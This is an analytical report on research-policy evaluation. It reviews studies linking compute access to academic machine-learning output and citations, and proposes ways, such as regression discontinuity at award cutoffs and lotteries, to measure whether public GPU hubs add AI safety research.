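In *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) examined whether academics move away from topics that need a lot of compute. They took the 25 machine-learning topics with the most publications, about 1.2 million papers in total, and counted terms such as "GPU" and "large-scale" in the abstracts from 2012 to 2021. Where such terms rose by 10%, the share of papers written by academics alone fell by 1.73%, or by 2.76% in language modelling. If these are proportional changes, a 1.73% fall would take an academic-only share of 80% to about 78.6%.

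A shortage of compute that drove academics out could explain the fall in the academic share of papers, but so could other things. Companies have more engineers and concentrate on research they can sell. When a topic becomes profitable, they start working on it with their large computers, and the academic share falls even if no academic leaves. A paper also stops counting as academic-only when an academic takes on a co-author from a company, even though the academic is still working on the topic. And the words in an abstract are only a rough measure of how much computing a paper used.

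Two smaller findings are more relevant to what a hub might do. First, shared public supercomputers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory made possible the largest model of its type from an academically led team, a protein model called ProtT5-XXL, although it used less than 1% of the compute behind the largest industry model. Second, access to a model can evidently change what academics study without giving them any GPUs. After Google openly released the language model BERT in 2018, the number of papers on BERT and its relatives at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, more than tripled between 2019 and 2021, to 65.

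Besiroglu and colleagues recommend that public computing programmes prioritise research that companies are likely to neglect, including interpretability, safety and security. Their data show the problem but not whether this remedy would work.

Hao and colleagues studied 6,517 papers on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind many AI products. That total seems to include some papers that conferences rejected. The main analysis covers 5,889 papers accepted at eight conferences between 2022 and 2024. They also surveyed 229 first authors about 312 papers. Citations correlated only modestly with the number of GPUs used, but more strongly with total computing speed. Papers that used more GPUs were also more likely to be accepted.

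The accepted papers used a median of four GPUs. Security papers tended to use less computing than the rest, though the difference could be due to chance. If the difference is real, it supports the view that much safety research does not need a large machine.

The main weakness is missing information. Only about one paper in six gave the number of GPUs used. Hao and colleagues had both the published count and the author's own count for 140 papers, and the author's count was higher for 46% of them. The survey also included only finished, publicly available papers, so it missed projects abandoned for lack of GPUs, which are the ones a hub might have saved.

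The most careful of the three is *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, published in August 2026. It covers 13,921 papers from three leading language-processing conferences between 2020 and 2025. For each paper that gave enough detail, it measures hardware capability by multiplying the number of GPUs by their maximum speed. It then takes 2,194 papers from 2020 to 2023, which were old enough to have collected citations, and ranks them by citations against others on the same topic from the same year.

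After adjustments for topic, conference, team size and number of organisations, hardware with ten times the capability was associated with a rise of 3.52 percentile points in a paper's citation ranking (95% confidence interval 1.27 to 5.77). A paper at the 50th percentile would move to somewhere between the 51st and the 56th. Adding hardware to the model raised the share of variation in rank that it explained by less than half a percentage point. With a different citation ranking, the estimate fell to 1.26 points and could have been zero.

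In each year from 2020 to 2023, the fifth of papers with the most computing capability had at least 84% of the total capability but no more than 32% of the citations. About 14.5% of these papers were among the most-cited tenth, compared with 9.1% of the others. Large machines may help some papers a great deal. For ten times the capability, expected citations rise by 61% in one model and about 19% in another. The estimates probably differ because the first model gives more weight to a few very highly cited papers.

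### Why none of them measures a hub

Hao and colleagues and the August 2026 study both found that papers with more computing get more citations, but that most of the difference in citations has other causes. Both also found that most authors use modest hardware. The studies differ on how far ahead companies are. Hao and colleagues found little difference between academic and industry papers in the number of GPUs, but they assigned each paper to the senior author's institution, which could hide a company's contribution. The August 2026 study and Besiroglu and colleagues found more powerful hardware in papers with industry authors. Besiroglu and colleagues put the gap at a factor of five at NeurIPS in 2021.

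None of the three records where the GPUs came from, which is a gap when judging a hub. A paper that used eight A100s looks the same whether the university owned them, a company lent them or a hub granted them. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* acknowledges that authors' affiliations don't show who had access to shared machines. It also can't measure the compute behind a paper whose authors used a model through an API.

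Strong groups attract both GPUs and citations, so a simple correlation makes computing look more useful than it is. But errors in the recorded number of GPUs normally weaken the correlation and make computing look less useful. Adding the authors' earlier record to the August 2026 model cut the estimate from 3.13 to 2.74 percentile points in the papers where that information was available. This suggests that reputation explains only some of the link, though ambition, skill and good luck are harder to record.

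Citations are also a poor measure of some safety research. If a team privately reports a dangerous fault to a developer and the developer fixes it, the work may be very useful and never be cited.

### An older study of university supercomputers

Economists and computer scientists tried to answer a similar question before the current demand for GPUs. *High Performance Computing Instrumentation and Research Productivity in U.S. Universities* (Apon, Ahalt and colleagues, 2010) used the Top500, a twice-yearly list of the world's fastest computers, to identify universities that had invested in large machines. Universities on the list tended to win more NSF money and publish more, but the advantage of a single purchase faded within about two years. Universities with strong science departments are also more likely to buy supercomputers, so the machines may not be the cause of the extra funding and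 publications.

A study of a hub should check whether the same universities also do better in a field that hardly uses large computers, such as English. A supercomputer should have little effect on research on novels, so if the English departments also do better, the likely explanation is that rich universities do better at everything.

### A worked example: 800 projects

Suppose a general hub has supported 800 projects. If 5% of them concern safety, that makes 40. If researchers would have done 60% of those anyway, 24 would have happened without the hub and 16 are additional. In general, with N projects, a safety share s and a share a that would have happened anyway:

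Additional safety projects = N × s × (1 − a) = 800 × 0.05 × 0.4 = 16

Both percentages are assumptions, and the result depends heavily on them.

| Share of projects on safety | 30% would have happened anyway | 60% anyway | 90% anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (16 projects) | 11 | 6 | 2 |
| 5% (40 projects) | 28 | 16 | 4 |
| 10% (80 projects) | 56 | 32 | 8 |

The 30% column matches the most optimistic evidence available, the Center for AI Safety's 2023 survey, in which 70% of responding laboratories said their project would be impossible in its current scope without the cluster. Some of them might still have run a smaller version of the project, so the share of projects that would not have happened at all without the cluster was probably below 70%.

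The formula counts each project as either additional or not, but many are partly additional. If 12 of the 24 projects that would have happened anyway ran at twice their original size, the hub added half of each, or the equivalent of six more projects. If the state took the hub's money from research grants that would have paid for five safety projects, those five must be subtracted. With both corrections, the hub's contribution is 16 + 6 − 5 = 17 projects.

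A hub can therefore support 800 projects and add very little to safety research. It may still be worth the money, because the other 760 projects may include excellent work on medicine or the climate that would not have happened without it.

### A test at the award line

The hardest number to find is the share of research using shared computing that would have happened without it, because finding it requires knowing what researchers do when they are refused access. Hubs that turn applicants away could find out what those applicants do instead.

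Many hubs rank applications by review score and accept them from the top until the computing time runs out. The last project accepted and the first one refused are usually of nearly equal quality, but only one gets the GPUs. If the accepted projects near the line later do much better than the refused ones near it, the award is the likely reason. Statisticians call this a regression discontinuity design. It uses an equation like this one:

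Y = α + τD + β(S − c) + γD(S − c) + ε

Y is the outcome, S is the review score, and c is the score at the award line. D is 1 for applicants who received an award and 0 for the rest, and ε is everything else that affects the outcome. The terms with β and γ account for better proposals tending to succeed more often anyway, and τ is the remaining jump in the outcome at the award line.

Suppose 60% of the applicants just above the line finish their study within two years, compared with 45% of those just below it. The jump is 15 percentage points, and an estimated 75% (45 ÷ 60) of the finished studies above the line would have happened anyway. In the example with 40 safety projects, that would leave 10 additional ones instead of 16, if projects near the line are typical. They may not be, since the best-scored groups can probably find GPUs elsewhere most easily.

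Some refused applicants will find GPUs elsewhere, and some winners will never use theirs. If 90% of applicants just above the line and 30% of those just below it end up with enough computing, the award changed access for 60% of applicants near the line. Dividing the 15-point effect of winning an award by 0.6 gives the effect of getting the computing, which is 25 percentage points for applicants whose access depended on the award. A hub should use the 15-point figure to judge what its awards achieve, and a state that wants to know how much computing matters should use the 25-point figure.

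A lottery would be an even better way to test whether shared computing changes research, because only chance would separate winners from losers. UKRI already draws lots for some of its Gateway awards, so it would only have to follow up both groups. But it makes awards every two weeks, so many losers may apply again and soon win. An analyst would have to compare applicants by the result of their first draw, even if some losers won later.

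### Outcomes fixed in advance

With enough outcomes to choose from, almost any hub can find one that improved. If an evaluator tests four independent outcomes at the usual 5% level and the hub has no effect on any of them, there is still an 18.5% chance that at least one will look significant (1 − 0.95^4). The evaluator should therefore publish the outcomes, the analysis and the rule for classifying projects before seeing any results, and name one outcome as the main one. The four effects suggest these:

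| Effect | Outcome to compare on the two sides of the line |
|---|---|
| More research | Studies finished within two years, including those with negative results |
| Different topics | Share of each applicant's later work that counts as safety research |
| Different people | Later studies led by people who had never used a large shared computer |
| Better results | Blind expert ratings, and whether another group could repeat the result |

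People who classify or rate the work should not know who received an award. Two years should be long enough for most projects. In a survey by Hao and colleagues, authors reported a median project length of 123 days, though publishing in a journal or at a conference adds months.

Citations would also make a bad main outcome because detecting a small effect takes many papers. If an award gave a team ten times the computing and moved its papers' citation ranking by 3.5 percentile points, as the August 2026 estimate suggests, an evaluator would need about 1,050 papers in each comparison group to have an 80% chance of detecting the change.

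Even the simpler outcome needs a large sample. To detect a difference between 60% and 45% with the same reliability, a plain comparison needs about 170 applicants on each side, or 340 in all. Comparing applicants on either side of an award line requires more, because scores and awards are closely related and the analysis has to separate their effects. *Broadening Access to AI Resources Through NAIRR Pilot* (Antypas, 2024) reports that NAIRR's first open call drew more than 150 requests, and many of those would have been far from the line. NAIRR would therefore have to combine several rounds.

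The effect on safety research is harder to measure at a general hub. If 5% of applicants work on safety, a study needs 6,800 applicants near the award cutoff to include 340 who do. A general hub can realistically measure whether its awards matter for research as a whole and whether they lead people to take up safety topics, but probably not whether they help existing safety projects. Measuring that requires several hubs to pool their data or a programme in which every applicant works on safety.

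The Alignment Project, a British fund for research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, could be used to test whether shared computing changes research. UK AISI, the government's AI Security Institute, reports that the fund's first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions, of which it shortlisted 101 and funded 60. The 41 shortlisted but unfunded projects are a natural comparison group. With groups this small, a simple comparison would reliably detect only a difference of about 28 percentage points or more. The fund supports researchers' time as well as compute, so the comparison would measure the effect of the whole grant. It would still be a useful trial of the method.

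### What hubs would have to release

Hubs already collect much of the information about successful applicants. Columbia University's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* tells researchers to expect progress updates after one month and six months, followed by a final report. NAIRR also gathers records of how much computing each project uses, and a copy of its call on Granted AI states that it may share them with funding agencies and researchers. For a test at the award line, a hub would have to add:

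- the score and rank of every application, including those it refused;
- the score at the line in each round, and any awards made as exceptions;
- the GPU-hours that each applicant requested, received and used;
- the title, abstract, career stage and type of institution for each application;
- whether refused applicants applied again, found computing elsewhere or gave up.

The last item requires a follow-up survey. People who were turned down have little reason to answer one, so the hub should ask them to agree to it when they apply, and perhaps pay them for their time. The hub should not publish their names or ideas, but an independent research team could use the records under a confidentiality agreement and publish only totals.

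The team would also need the scores to check that the test is fair. If many more applications sit just above the line than just below it, reviewers may have raised the scores of applicants they favoured. Applicants on the two sides should also have had similar publication records before the award, since the GPUs can't have affected papers that were already published.

Even a good test of this kind would miss effects that occur before anyone applies, such as a researcher choosing a safety topic because a hub exists or moving to a member university. To find such effects, an evaluator could compare member institutions with similar non-members before and after the members join. If safety papers rise from 20 to 35 a year at the members and from 20 to 30 at the non-members, the estimated effect is five additional papers a year, assuming the two groups would otherwise have grown alike. Three institutions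 joined Empire AI in 2025, after the founders had begun to use Alpha, so an evaluator could make a small comparison of early and late members. The evaluator could count earlier papers from public records, but would have to survey researchers about what they plan to study before they get access.
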